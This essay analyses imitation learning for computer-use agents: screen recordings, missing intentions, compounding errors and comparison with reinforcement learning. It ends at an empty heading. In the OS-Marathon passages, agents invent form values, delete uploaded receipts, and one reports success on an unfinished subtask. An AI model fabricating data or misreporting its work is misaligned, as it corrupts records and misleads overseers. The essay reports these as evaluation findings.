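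Pixels2Play had earlier played badly despite excellent training results because its training frames differed from the live game's in ways that were hard to see. The training videos had gone through lossy compression, while the live game had not, and the software shrank the frames slightly differently in each case. Distorting the images during training reduced the problem. An office agent trained on compressed online video could have the same trouble with a sharp, live desktop.

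These results suggest that prediction error is a good guide when developers add more data from the same source and test the model in similar conditions. It is much less reliable when the new data comes from a different source, as online video usually does.

### Software absent from the training data

Some skills should carry over to unfamiliar programs, because many programs have menus, scroll bars and a cancel button, and Ctrl+S often saves a file. But a model that knows these conventions could still misunderstand "close period" in an accounting program and lock the books a week early.

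A good test would be to train an agent without any accounting programs and then give it work in one. Standard Intelligence and Induction Labs do not appear to have published such a test. Player2 evaluated Pixels2Play only on games that were also in the training data.

FDM-1's driving comes closest to showing that these skills transfer to a new kind of task, since a real street is very different from a desktop. However, its training data includes video game playthroughs, and steering a car on a screen with arrow keys resembles a racing game. The model also needed extra driving data, though less than an hour of it.

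Induction Labs tested Photon-1 on billiards and checkers, which it says were absent from the pretraining video. After fine-tuning on 10,000 simulated billiards games, Photon-1 predicted the balls' movements with an average error of 0.47, compared with 1.15 for a language model and 1.44 for a model with Photon-1's design but no video pretraining. After fine-tuning on 20,000 tournament checkers games, Photon-1 also chose better moves than both other models. Screen video therefore seems to teach a model something general about how images change. But Photon-1 was fine-tuned on thousands of games, far more examples than a new employee gets before using an unfamiliar program.

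Dyna's robots show why it is risky to rely on a developer's own tests. Dyna-2 and its predecessor, Dyna-1, both passed nearly every test in the company's own facilities, but at customer sites new to both, Dyna-2 passed 87% of the time and Dyna-1 only 46%. The two models also differ in design, so human video may not explain the whole gap.

Standard Intelligence does not treat this kind of generalisation as solved. It writes that transformative AI must work "far out of" its training data and actively build skills in new environments, which it calls a substantial shift from how developers train models today.

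## Do recordings leave out the thinking behind the work?

To work in unfamiliar software, an agent needs to know what people were trying to achieve with their clicks. Critics object that recordings often leave this out. Two people can make the same clicks for different reasons, and those reasons may come from memory, a meeting or a phone message. A model that copies the clicks can therefore learn the wrong rule.

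### Two accountants, one edit

Suppose Ana and Ben are accountants at different firms. Each opens a $12,000 invoice marked "heating work", changes its category from "Repairs" to "Equipment" and saves it. The category matters because firms usually deduct the cost of a repair at once but spread the cost of equipment over several years. Ana makes the change because she phoned the building manager and learned that the invoice was for a new boiler. Ben is following a rule, agreed at a meeting at his firm, that anything above $10,000 counts as equipment.

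The two recordings look the same, but Ana and Ben would treat later invoices differently.

| Next invoice, also marked "heating work" | Ana's choice | Ben's choice |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 for repairs to old pipes | Repairs | Equipment |
| $4,000 for a small new boiler | Equipment | Repairs |

A model trained on both recordings might learn to move every heating invoice to Equipment. That rule fits everything in its training data, but it would get one of these two invoices wrong at each firm. The model also wouldn't learn to phone the building manager, because the call never appeared on the screen.

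With enough of Ben's invoices, a model could learn that the category changes at $10,000. Ana's case is harder because nothing on the screen shows which of her heating invoices are for equipment. Suppose 40% of them are. The best a model can do is predict a 40% chance that she will move any given invoice. If it chooses at random using that probability, it will move about 40% of the invoices and get about 52% right, while leaving every invoice in Repairs would get 60% right.

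When the real cause of an action is missing from the recording, even a much larger model can't find it. This differs from causal confusion, where the cause is in the recording but the model relies on something else. No one seems to have measured how much office work depends on facts that never appear on the screen.

### Mistaking a guess for evidence

Missing information causes a further problem once the model starts to act. In *Shaking the foundations*, a 2021 DeepMind report, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues illustrate this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. From recordings of the expert, a model learns that people open each box half the time and always find the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, which is reasonable. But it then predicts with certainty that it will find the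 prize, although the real chance is one half. The researchers call this self-delusion.

Their longer example is a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator doesn't know which machine is best, so it starts by giving each a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it tries machine 3 and loses.

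| How the imitator treats its own choice | Its new estimate that machine 3 is best |
|---|---|
| As if an expert had made it | 33% |
| As a guess | 8% |

A loss on machine 3 should cut the odds that it is the best machine to a third, since a loss is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one. But an expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best, so an imitator that treats its own choice as an expert's also multiplies those odds by six. The imitator therefore doubles its odds that machine 3 is the best every time it plays that machine and loses.

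In symbols, let $\theta$ be the hidden fact (which machine is best), $a$ the choice and $o$ the result. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The upper line includes $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that an expert who knew the hidden fact would make this choice. An expert's choice is good evidence about that fact, but the imitator's guess provides none. Writing $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks the action as the imitator's own and removes the factor.

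Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 plays with each formula. With the upper formula, the imitator settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. One imitator played machine 3 nineteen times, though that machine paid out only five times. With the lower formula, all three imitators were mostly playing the best machine by the end.

An office agent could make the same mistake. It guesses that a heating invoice is for equipment and moves it to the Equipment category. Later, while preparing the year's accounts, it finds the invoice there. In its training data, accountants who moved an invoice usually had a reason, so the agent treats the category as settled and bases further entries on it.

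The researchers propose training the model to learn from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them. The model acts, an expert shows what they would have done in the same situation, and training makes the expert's action more probable. The expert has to be available during training. A recording can't replace them, because if the model leaves an invoice where it is and the recorded accountant moved it, the rest of the recording follows from a choice the model didn't make. Switching to another recording doesn't help either, because the accountant in it may have known something different. The researchers conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions".

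*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) proves that practice in the environment can also solve the problem if the model's history eventually reveals the hidden fact and the model can recover from early mistakes. In the paper's version of the slot-machine game, some cloned models were still repeating their first random choice after 2,000 plays, even though they had the full history of wins and losses. Cloning worked well in other versions, and a small change in the amount of noise could determine whether it worked. On several simulated control tasks, cloned models did worse with a history than without one.

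*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) proposes another use of practice. The imitator explores, learns to infer the hidden fact from what happens, and then works out what the expert probably knew in each recording. But an agent could not find out what the heating company installed by exploring a copy of Ana's accounting program.

Ortega and colleagues point out that self-delusion matters much less when the screen or the instruction reveals what the expert knew. Tasks like those in OSWorld come with a stated goal, so a high score there is little evidence about this problem. Language models have the same problem, since they learn from writers who knew things they didn't write down. They have become useful anyway, perhaps partly because developers train them further on the models' own attempts.

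### Writing the reasons in

If recordings lack reasons, somebody can add them. The main test of this on desktop data is OpenCUA. Wang and colleagues recruited students, crowd workers and staff of annotation companies to record demonstrations for it. They gave them a list of about 200 applications and websites and let them choose or invent the tasks, but asked for tasks of more than 15 steps. The recording cost about $20,000.

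They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the reasoning for each step, in three roles:

- A reflector compares the screenshots before and after an action and judges whether the step was correct and necessary. Training skips the bad steps, but the reasoning for later steps can mention the mistake and how to fix it.
- A generator receives the goal, the earlier steps, the screenshots and the action itself, with a red marker where the mouse acted. It writes what the person might have been thinking, including a plan and what they remembered from earlier.
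- A summarizer rewrites vague task descriptions and scores the whole demonstration.

This cost about $0.60 per task, roughly two-thirds of what it cost to record a person doing the task.

Models trained on about 27,000 demonstrations without the reasoning completed only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks, while the full recipe, which included the reasoning, reached 18.5%. The full recipe also changed other things, such as the mix of training data, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of the reasoning. In a cleaner test, Wang and colleagues compared their detailed reasoning with the shorter kind from an earlier project, and the score rose from 11.5% to 15.3%. Their largest model, with 72 billion parameters, later reached 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified.

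The reasoning seems to help mostly during training. When the model that scored 18.5% acted without first writing down a thought, it still scored 16.9%. The difference is about six tasks, which could be chance.

OpenCUA doesn't establish whether the written reasons were the real reasons for the actions. Its demonstrations are also an easy case. For example, an annotator told to insert a table with five rows and two columns into a slide has no private reason for doing so beyond the instruction.

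*ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings to guide an agent instead of to train it. Its recorder captures the screen, mouse and keyboard, and GPT-4o turns each action into a short note covering what is on the screen, what the person intends, what they do and what should happen next. The agent uses these notes as a flexible plan when it gets a similar task.

For each of 361 tasks based on OSWorld, a person first demonstrated a variant of the task. For example, the person showed the agent how to copy a single picture before it had to copy a whole set of files into a new folder. The agent completed 60.1% of the tasks. We can't compare this with ordinary OSWorld scores, because other agents get no demonstration. On a sample of 30 tasks, the agent completed 19 with the demonstration and 11 without it.

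The notes contain useful know-how. In one task, an agent without a demonstration edited a file but never copied it into the folder that the version-control program was tracking, then repeatedly tried to submit a change that wasn't there. The guided agent copied the file first. But the stated intentions can be shallow. For a click on the search bar, the stated intention is to search. Zhang and colleagues removed the actions and the intentions together in their 30-task test, so the test can't separate their effects, and the intentions may have contributed little.

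### Can a longer history reveal the reasons?

Advocates can reply that a model with enough context will infer what people want. Ben may have opened the firm's accounting policy an hour before editing the invoice. In that case, a model that can process the whole morning's recording would have the rule as context for his edit.

The best data on this question comes from *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein et al., 2026), which used a month of phone recordings from 20 people, 1,800 hours in total. The paper's model writes notes about what the user seems to be doing, looks up relevant notes from earlier days, and then predicts the next few actions. Training rewards the model when its predictions match what the user did next. Its predictions scored 79% higher than those of a model simply fine-tuned on the recordings.

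Even so, only 17.1% of its predictions were a reasonable match, scoring at least 0.5 out of 1 for similarity from an AI judge. This rose to 26% when the model was highly confident. These low rates suggest that a month of history leaves much about people's intentions unclear. But a wrong prediction doesn't always mean that the model misunderstood the person, since there may have been many sensible things to do next.

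Real recordings are also messier than demonstrations. *PIRA-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can infer what users want, describes these recordings as several tasks mixed with idle scrolling and random browsing. Before a model can infer why Ana changed the invoice, it has to identify which of her other actions that morning were related to the change.

### Asking people to think aloud

Ana's recording would be far more useful if she had said aloud, "The building manager says it's a new boiler." Psychologists have long asked people to say what they are thinking while they solve problems. A common worry is that talking changes how people work, but *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence of this.

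In their own experiment, 640 people thought aloud while trying to make 24 out of four numbers. They averaged 125 seconds per puzzle, compared with 118 for people who weren't asked to speak. They solved 49% of the puzzles, while the other group solved 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. An employer who wanted the data might accept a slowdown of about 6%.

Getting people to say something useful was harder. Software reminded participants to speak after 20 seconds of silence, but the researchers still had to discard 1,240 of the 6,400 attempts because the speech contained nothing relevant. Participants were paid, and each puzzle took at most three minutes. Over an eight-hour day in a shared office, people would probably say much less. *PointAloud* (2026), a paper on software for thinking aloud, lists some of the obstacles: people don't know what the system is capturing, feel little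 encouragement to talk, and need to get something worthwhile in return.

Tutorials already include narration. *VideoAgentTrek* used a model to write an inner monologue for each action, and gave it what the presenter said from a minute before the action to a minute after. The narration probably makes the reasons in the monologue more accurate, but the part that comes after the action can add hindsight. If a presenter clicks a button and then says "that's the wrong menu", the monologue for the click could mention the mistake before the presenter had noticed it.

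### Are plausible reasons good enough?

Most people won't narrate their work, so developers will probably use language models to add the reasons afterwards. *GUI-Libra* (2026) compares seven earlier datasets of web and phone use, four of which contain no written reasoning.

Invented reasons are hard to test on recordings of people because nobody knows what the people were thinking. In *CoT-Factory*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using synthetic trajectories of command-line work, for which they had the original reasoning. They hid that reasoning, trained a model to reconstruct it from the earlier steps and the chosen action, and used the reconstructed reasoning to train a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B. They then tested that model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

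| What the small model trained on | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 18.4% |
| Actions without reasoning | 3.3% |
| Actions with reasons from three earlier methods | 10.5% to 13.5% |
| Actions with their reconstructed reasons | 27.0% |
| Actions with the original reasons | 28.5% |

Good reconstructions were almost as useful as the original reasoning on this test. They recovered an average of 68% of the benefit across all eight measures in the study. Training on poor reconstructions made the model worse than it was before.

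Training on actions alone did the most harm. But Qwen3.5-4B normally reasons before it acts, and this training taught it to skip that reasoning. A model built from the start to act without written reasoning, such as Standard Intelligence's FDM-1, might not fail in the same way.

A plausible reason can also be false. Zhu and colleagues found reasons that made the recorded action easy to predict but contained arithmetic errors or misreadings of the situation. Having a language model judge the reasoning as a whole didn't improve the results. Splitting it into separate claims and plans and checking each against the earlier steps raised the score on a 50-task sample from 31.3% to 37.3%.

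The same difficulty arises with screen video. *SERUM* (Phu, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model labelling people's intentions in a single pass tends to invent details and mix up when things happened. The paper's system goes over a recording several times, using its earlier labels as context. The labels are evaluated by how well each one predicts the next, but they can be consistent with each other and still be wrong about what the person intended.

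A language model asked to explain Ana's edit might write that the invoice is above the limit for equipment, because many firms have a rule like Ben's. That sounds right and would explain the recorded click, but it's false. Training on it would teach the agent to apply Ben's rule at Ana's firm and to give a convincing explanation each time. A strict check might reject the reason because nothing in the recording mentions a limit. But the check can't supply the true reason, so the agent would have only the click to learn from.

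*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a way to train models without written-in reasons. The model sees an expert's action and an alternative of its own, in random order, and is rewarded for picking the expert's, whatever reasoning it uses. Models trained this way outperformed models that had learned from written reflections. This suggests that an agent doesn't always need the person's actual reason if it can find a good one in the information it has, though it couldn't do so for Ana's invoice.

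### Can recordings stand alone?

Recordings may be enough for skills where the screen shows nearly everything that matters, such as shaping a gear in a 3D program. For work that depends on the reasons behind the actions, the published successes all rely on models that had already learned from text. Language models wrote the reasoning for OpenCUA and the notes for ShowUI-Aloha, and the agents that used that reasoning and those notes were also built on language models. Recordings contain some text, but much less than developers already have, so there is little reason to make a model learn language from recordings alone.

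Starting from a language model could make the agent better at noticing that something is missing, though it still wouldn't have what Ana heard on the phone. Language models have already learned that a new boiler is equipment, that a pipe repair isn't, and that "heating work" could mean either, so the agent could ask the building manager which it was. But copying Ana's recording would teach it to change the category without asking. Developers would need to record the call as well, or train the agent separately to ask when it lacks information.

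## Do copied skills hold up over long tasks?

Even when the screen shows everything a worker knew, a model that copies the worker will sometimes make mistakes. Suppose it is totalling the bookkeeper's expenses and clicks one row too low, so that its formula overwrites a supplier's name. The people in the recordings rarely did this, so the model has few examples of what to do next and is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it to an even less familiar screen. Distribution shift of this kind can turn one mistake into many, and a longer task gives the model more chances to make the first one.

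### From one slip to many

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that a cloned model makes a mistake at a given step, averaged over the situations that the expert meets, and let $T$ be the number of steps. The chance that the model slips at some point is at most $T\epsilon$. In the worst case, it never finds its way back and gets every later step wrong, which costs at most $T$ mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

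$$T \times T\epsilon = T^2\epsilon$$

A model with an error rate of 0.0001 per step has at most a 2% chance of slipping during a 200-step task. A slip can lead to up to 200 mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes is at most 4. Doubling the length of the task raises this bound to 16.

If a slip is equally likely early or late, about half the task is left when it happens, so a more realistic worst case is 2 mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example that comes very close to this. A model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct item before it, but in use it must rely on its own previous prediction. With the same length and error rate, their formula gives 1.98 mistakes. So mistakes can actually grow with the square of the task's length, although the bound doesn't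 show how often they do.

### Having an expert correct the model

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a model on an expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model attempt the task and save the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each one.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again and repeat.

The model now learns from the situations its own mistakes lead to. Let $\epsilon$ be its error rate in those situations, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total number of mistakes if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine that the model does the first part of a task and the expert finishes it. Lengthening the model's part by one step adds at most $u$ mistakes, and only if the model gets that step wrong, so it adds at most $u\epsilon$ on average. Over all $T$ steps,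 the expected number of mistakes is at most

$$uT\epsilon$$

If a wrong action causes no further mistakes, $u$ is 1 and the bound for 200 steps falls from 4 to 0.02. If a mistake leads to ten wrong steps before the expert is back on course, the bound is 0.2. If nobody can repair the damage, $u$ can be as large as 200, and the bound is 4 again. DAgger therefore helps most with mistakes an expert could undo, such as a misplaced formula, and least with mistakes such as a payment to the wrong supplier. The comparison also somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because an error rate of 0.0001 is probably harder to reach on unfamiliar screens than on the expert's own.

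The obstacle is the expert's time. In one test, on the game *Super Mario Bros.*, Ross and colleagues got the answers from a near-optimal planning program. No such program exists for most office work, so an accountant would have to judge thousands of screens the model had reached.

*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* describes a cheaper version, used to train the game-playing model Pixels2Play. A person watched the model play, took control when it got stuck, guided it back to a normal situation and then let it continue. From these sessions, the model trained only on the person's actions, which made up less than 1% of the data. The tests in *Doom* and *Quake* lasted at most two minutes per run, so they are weak evidence about long tasks.

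p(doom)'s recorder could make something similar possible for programming. It saves a copy of the project just before each edit by an AI agent, so a developer can later restart from that point with a different model and collect the new model's own attempts. Someone would still have to correct them.

### How reliable does each step have to be?

Office tasks often succeed or fail as a whole. If no error can be repaired and each of a task's $T$ steps has the same independent chance $\epsilon$ of going wrong, the chance of finishing correctly is $(1-\epsilon)^T$.

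| Error rate per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 13% | almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |

A model that gets 99% of steps right would therefore fail most 200-step tasks. To finish 90% of these tasks, it could make only about one error in 1,900 steps.

A model that can recover from its errors is much more likely to succeed. If it notices and repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do any harm, the chance of success becomes $(1-(1-r)\epsilon)^T$. With a 1% error rate and 95% of errors repaired, the chance is 90%. Learning to repair 19 out of 20 mistakes thus helps as much as making 20 times fewer of them. The formula ignores the extra steps that repairs take. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

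Steps also differ in how much they matter. In that paper's main example, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the session. Clumsy scrolling matters little if the agent is careful with the few actions it can't undo.

How easily an agent can undo a mistake depends partly on the software. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 repetitive office tasks of roughly 50 to 200 steps, such as entering a stack of receipts into an expense report. The best agent, GPT-5.4, completed 67% of the subtasks (one receipt, for example) in web forms, but only 29% in spreadsheets and 24% in documents. People completed 76% to 83% in all three. The researchers think agents did better in web forms because the forms limit what an agent can do and usually let it go back, whereas one stray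 drag can ruin a spreadsheet. The tasks also differed, so this may not explain the whole gap.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, start from the number of demonstrations instead, and find that the length of the task can disappear from the result. For a model trained with the usual logarithmic loss, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

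$$\text{expert's reward} - \text{model's reward} \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Both rewards are averages per task. $R$ is the largest total reward possible on a task, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could produce.

The proof compares the model and the expert over whole tasks instead of single steps. The two follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the task is the same whichever of them is in control. The logarithmic loss measures the probability of the whole series of actions, so training reduces this chance directly. If the model departs from the expert's path, it can't lose more than $R$.

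This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell. A 2% chance of making an error somewhere in 200 steps means an error rate of about 0.0001 per step. If training on the same number of 2,000-step demonstrations also gives a 2% chance of an error over the whole task, the error rate per step must be ten times lower. That is plausible because the longer demonstrations contain ten times as many actions to learn from.

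The result depends on several conditions, and computer work meets only some of them.

| Condition | Does computer work meet it? |
|---|---|
| Training uses the logarithmic loss | Yes, usually |
| The same weights choose the action at every step | Yes |
| The total reward doesn't grow with the length of the task | Yes, if only finishing counts |
| The expert always acts the same way in the same situation | No |
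| One of the possible models could act exactly like the expert | Often not |

If every correctly entered invoice earns a reward, $R$ grows with the number of invoices, and so does the bound, though this is still slower than growth with the square of that number.

Differences between people make learning slower. When the expert's choices vary, cutting the gap between the model's performance and the expert's to a tenth can take a hundred times as many demonstrations, rather than ten times as many. Only variation that affects the outcome slows learning, so it doesn't matter if people save a file in different ways.

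The last condition is the most doubtful, because a model can't act exactly like someone whose reasons never reached the screen. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when no available model matches the expert, standard training can multiply the unavoidable mismatch by roughly the length of the task. They list hidden information among the possible causes. They show that no training method that adds up a separate loss for each step can avoid this growth in general. A method that compares whole sequences can, but it is impractical to compute. So if Ana heard a fact on the phone, a model without that fact might choose one wrong category in a short task but make a series of wrong entries in a year's accounts.

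Foster and colleagues also varied the length of tasks from 50 to 500 steps for a simulated walking figure and the Atari game *Beamrider*, and the cloned models did no worse on the longer tasks. But a model that had to close a series of open brackets in the right order did worse as the series got longer. The researchers found that the expert's behaviour also became more complicated in that case. A long project seems more like the brackets than like walking, because a worker has to keep track of more and more unfinished work. In all these experiments, the expert was a neural network and the imitator had the same design, so the imitator could in principle copy it exactly. This may not be possible when the expert is a person, such as an accountant.

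The formula is also of little use for estimating how many recordings a company needs, because real models learn from far fewer demonstrations than it requires. If we simply count every possible setting of a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, the guarantee becomes informative only with more than 600 billion demonstrations.

### Typing and mouse movement

The theory is much less encouraging for actions that can take any value in a range, such as the angle of a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes systems in which a cloned model's errors grow exponentially with the length of the task, even though small disturbances die away by themselves.

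The paper's proof uses two systems that must be controlled differently. The expert's demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell them apart, and a model that copies the expert closely will destabilise one of them. This applies to any method that learns only from the expert's trajectories, as long as the resulting model responds smoothly and predictably to what it observes. In one of the paper's simulations, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the learned models.

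Typing, by contrast, is discrete, since a person either presses K or doesn't. Choosing a menu item or a keyboard shortcut is also discrete. For such actions, the quadratic bound is the worst case, and Foster and colleagues' result applies when its conditions hold.

Mouse movement looks continuous, but its errors seem unlikely to grow exponentially in ordinary office work. Agents trained on Wang and colleagues' demonstrations choose where to click, and any point inside the button will do. FDM-1 moves the pointer frame by frame, but it chooses from a fixed set of movement sizes and can correct its course after each frame. A pointer that is five pixels off also stays five pixels off until something moves it, whereas a car pointing slightly the wrong way drifts further from its lane. Exponential growth is a more serious possibility in freehand drawing, in shaping a 3D model by dragging, and in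 FDM-1's drive around San Francisco.

Even there, the theorem shows only that some systems are this hard. Foster and colleagues' walking figure moves its joints continuously, yet models trained to imitate it did no worse on longer tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to reduce the problem, such as predicting several actions at once or using a diffusion policy, a type of model that can represent quite different ways to act in the same situation.

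### What long recordings add

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even simple cloning avoids runaway errors if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Unedited recordings should provide some of this spread, because people make mistakes. A bookkeeper who enters the wrong range, notices an odd total and presses Ctrl+Z shows the model a mistake and how to fix it. Tutorials usually leave such mistakes out. Sessions as long as AGI-CAST's 12 hours can also show someone discovering in the afternoon that a morning decision was wrong. p(doom), which wants to train models on such sessions, has no results yet.

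Models make different mistakes from people, though. In one OS-Marathon task, an agent clicked "Upload Receipt" before opening any receipt, then invented a date and an amount for the form. A bookkeeper would rarely do this, so recordings of bookkeepers won't show how to recover from it. DAgger would provide examples of recovery, because it collects corrections for the model's own mistakes.

Training on long recordings doesn't give a model a longer memory. FDM-1 can take in 1 hour 40 minutes of video, and a working month of 160 hours is 96 times as long. By the second day, the agent can no longer see a decision from the first morning unless it kept a note. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) presents software that keeps a record of a task's progress for the agent. On 34 long tasks from OSWorld 2.0, the software tripled the number that Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed. Recordings might help indirectly,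 since people write to-do lists and search their old emails, and a model could copy those habits.

There are also few independent examples of very long work. In Foster and colleagues' formula, $n$ is the number of whole demonstrations, whatever their length. Standard Intelligence's 11 million hours of recordings could contain 660 million one-minute tasks but at most about 69,000 working months, and its 40,000 hours of contractor recordings could contain at most 250. The actual number of month-long recordings in each set is probably close to zero, because online videos and contractors' tasks are short. A month of recorded work would still contain thousands of examples of opening files and checking totals, but it might contain only one of someone giving up on a plan after three weeks, the kind of decision that only long recordings can show.

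### Results on long computer tasks

OpenCUA-7B, a small agent fine-tuned on Wang and colleagues' human demonstrations, did very badly on OS-Marathon.

| | Subtasks completed |
|---|---|
| OpenCUA-7B | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% |
| People | 81% |

All of OpenCUA-7B's successes were in note-taking tasks. It completed no subtasks in expense reports, insurance claims, exam grading or academic records. But these failures aren't good evidence that errors compound, because Wu and colleagues found that the agent had trouble even with basic operations, such as opening a receipt and reading the amount. A better test would compare one cloned agent's performance on short and long versions of the same office task. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

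The evidence on long tasks comes from stronger agents that do not rely on imitation alone. *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma et al., 2026) built 347 long tasks by joining two to four OSWorld tasks each, and the best of four agents completed 31% of them. If an agent completed 80% of single tasks and its failures were independent, it would complete 64% of the pairs and 41% of the chains of four. Unless the agents completed far fewer than 80% of single tasks, joining the tasks made each one harder.

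In the original *OSWorld 2.0* tests from June 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models whose results were plotted by task length completed a task longer than 163 minutes. Newer models do better overall, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 44%. The length of task that AI agents complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. If errors occur at a constant rate, each doubling means the rate of unrepaired errors has halved, so compounding error doesn't set a fixed limit on task length.

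Many of the remaining failures seem to come from mistakes that agents don't notice. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) examined 150 attempts that tests had marked as failures and found that about 15% of those verdicts were wrong. Among the real failures, poor planning and checking were more common than errors in carrying out an action. Dong, however, lists misplaced clicks as an important cause of failure. In OSWorld 2.0, every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

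Wu and colleagues give an example of what an unnoticed mistake can do. They split each task among agents, one for each receipt. In one attempt, the first four agents succeeded, but the fifth deleted receipts that were already uploaded, looked for them in the wrong folder and gave up. The sixth found a form with the figures filled in and no receipt attached. It uploaded its own receipt, never entered the amount, and reported success. Overall, splitting the work reduced the share of completed subtasks from 25% to 16%.

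Checking each action helps. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), from the openJiuwen team at Huawei, describes an agent that gets a report and a new screenshot after each action. Together with other changes, this raised the score on the OSWorld-Verified benchmark to 93.5%, about ten points above Anthropic's own agent with the same model. However, most of its tasks are short.

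A recording can also help an agent with a long task without being used for training. Wu and colleagues recorded a person completing a few of the repeated subtasks, and let an agent look up the relevant steps as it worked. The share of subtasks the agent completed rose from 25% to 41%. But it didn't always follow the demonstration, and once it strayed, the demonstration couldn't help it recover.

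## How do recordings compare with reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so it gets practice with the situations its mistakes lead to. Recordings of people rarely include those situations. But a recording contains an answer for every step, whereas reinforcement learning on a long task may give the model only a pass or fail after hours of work.

### Feedback on a task of 500 actions

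Suppose a bookkeeper needs 500 actions to close a month's accounts. A model trained on the recording has to predict all 500, and it learns most from the ones it didn't expect. We can measure the surprise in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. An action that the model gave probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. If the model gives 95% to each of 450 routine actions and 25% to each of the other 50, the recording carries

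$$450 \times (-\log_2 0.95) + 50 \times (-\log_2 0.25) \approx 33 + 100 = 133 \text{ bits}$$

In reinforcement learning, the model closes the accounts itself and a program checks the result. If the model passes with probability $q$, the result of one attempt carries on average

$$-q \log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q) \text{ bits}$$

This is never more than one bit, and it falls to 0.14 bits when the model passes only 2% of the time.

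| What the model learns from | Actions | Information |
|---|---|---|
| One recording | 500 | 133 bits |
| One attempt, with a 50% pass rate | 500 | 1 bit |
| 64 attempts, with a 50% pass rate | 32,000 | 64 bits |
| 64 attempts, with a 2% pass rate | 32,000 | 9 bits |

The reward also doesn't show which actions deserve the credit. Let $h_t$ be everything that happened before step $t$. Behaviour cloning and a simple form of reinforcement learning change the model's weights in these directions:

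$$\text{cloning: } \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \qquad\quad \text{reinforcement: } (r - \bar r) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Both methods use the same sum, which makes every action in the sequence more probable. Reinforcement learning multiplies it by one number, the attempt's reward $r$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) minus the group's average reward $\bar r$. If four of 64 attempts pass, that number is about 0.94 for the four and −0.06 for the rest. If a successful attempt began by opening the wrong file, that click therefore gets as much credit as the entry that made the accounts balance. Only many more attempts can average out such accidents.

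However, the bit count overstates how much useful information the recording contains. Most of the bookkeeper's 50 surprising actions may be harmless choices, such as which receipt to enter first. If only five affect the result, the useful information shrinks from 133 bits to 10. The reward depends only on whether the accounts came out right, and it reflects the model's own behaviour, including compounding errors that a recording of a competent person won't contain.

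Developers can make rewards more informative by giving partial credit. The graders in *OSWorld 2.0* check an average of 27 things per task, such as whether a claim form has the right amount and the right supporting document. This raises the maximum information in a reward from one bit to about 27, although the actual amount is lower because the checks tend to pass or fail together. Partial credit also takes more work because someone has to write each check.

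### Toby Ord's estimate

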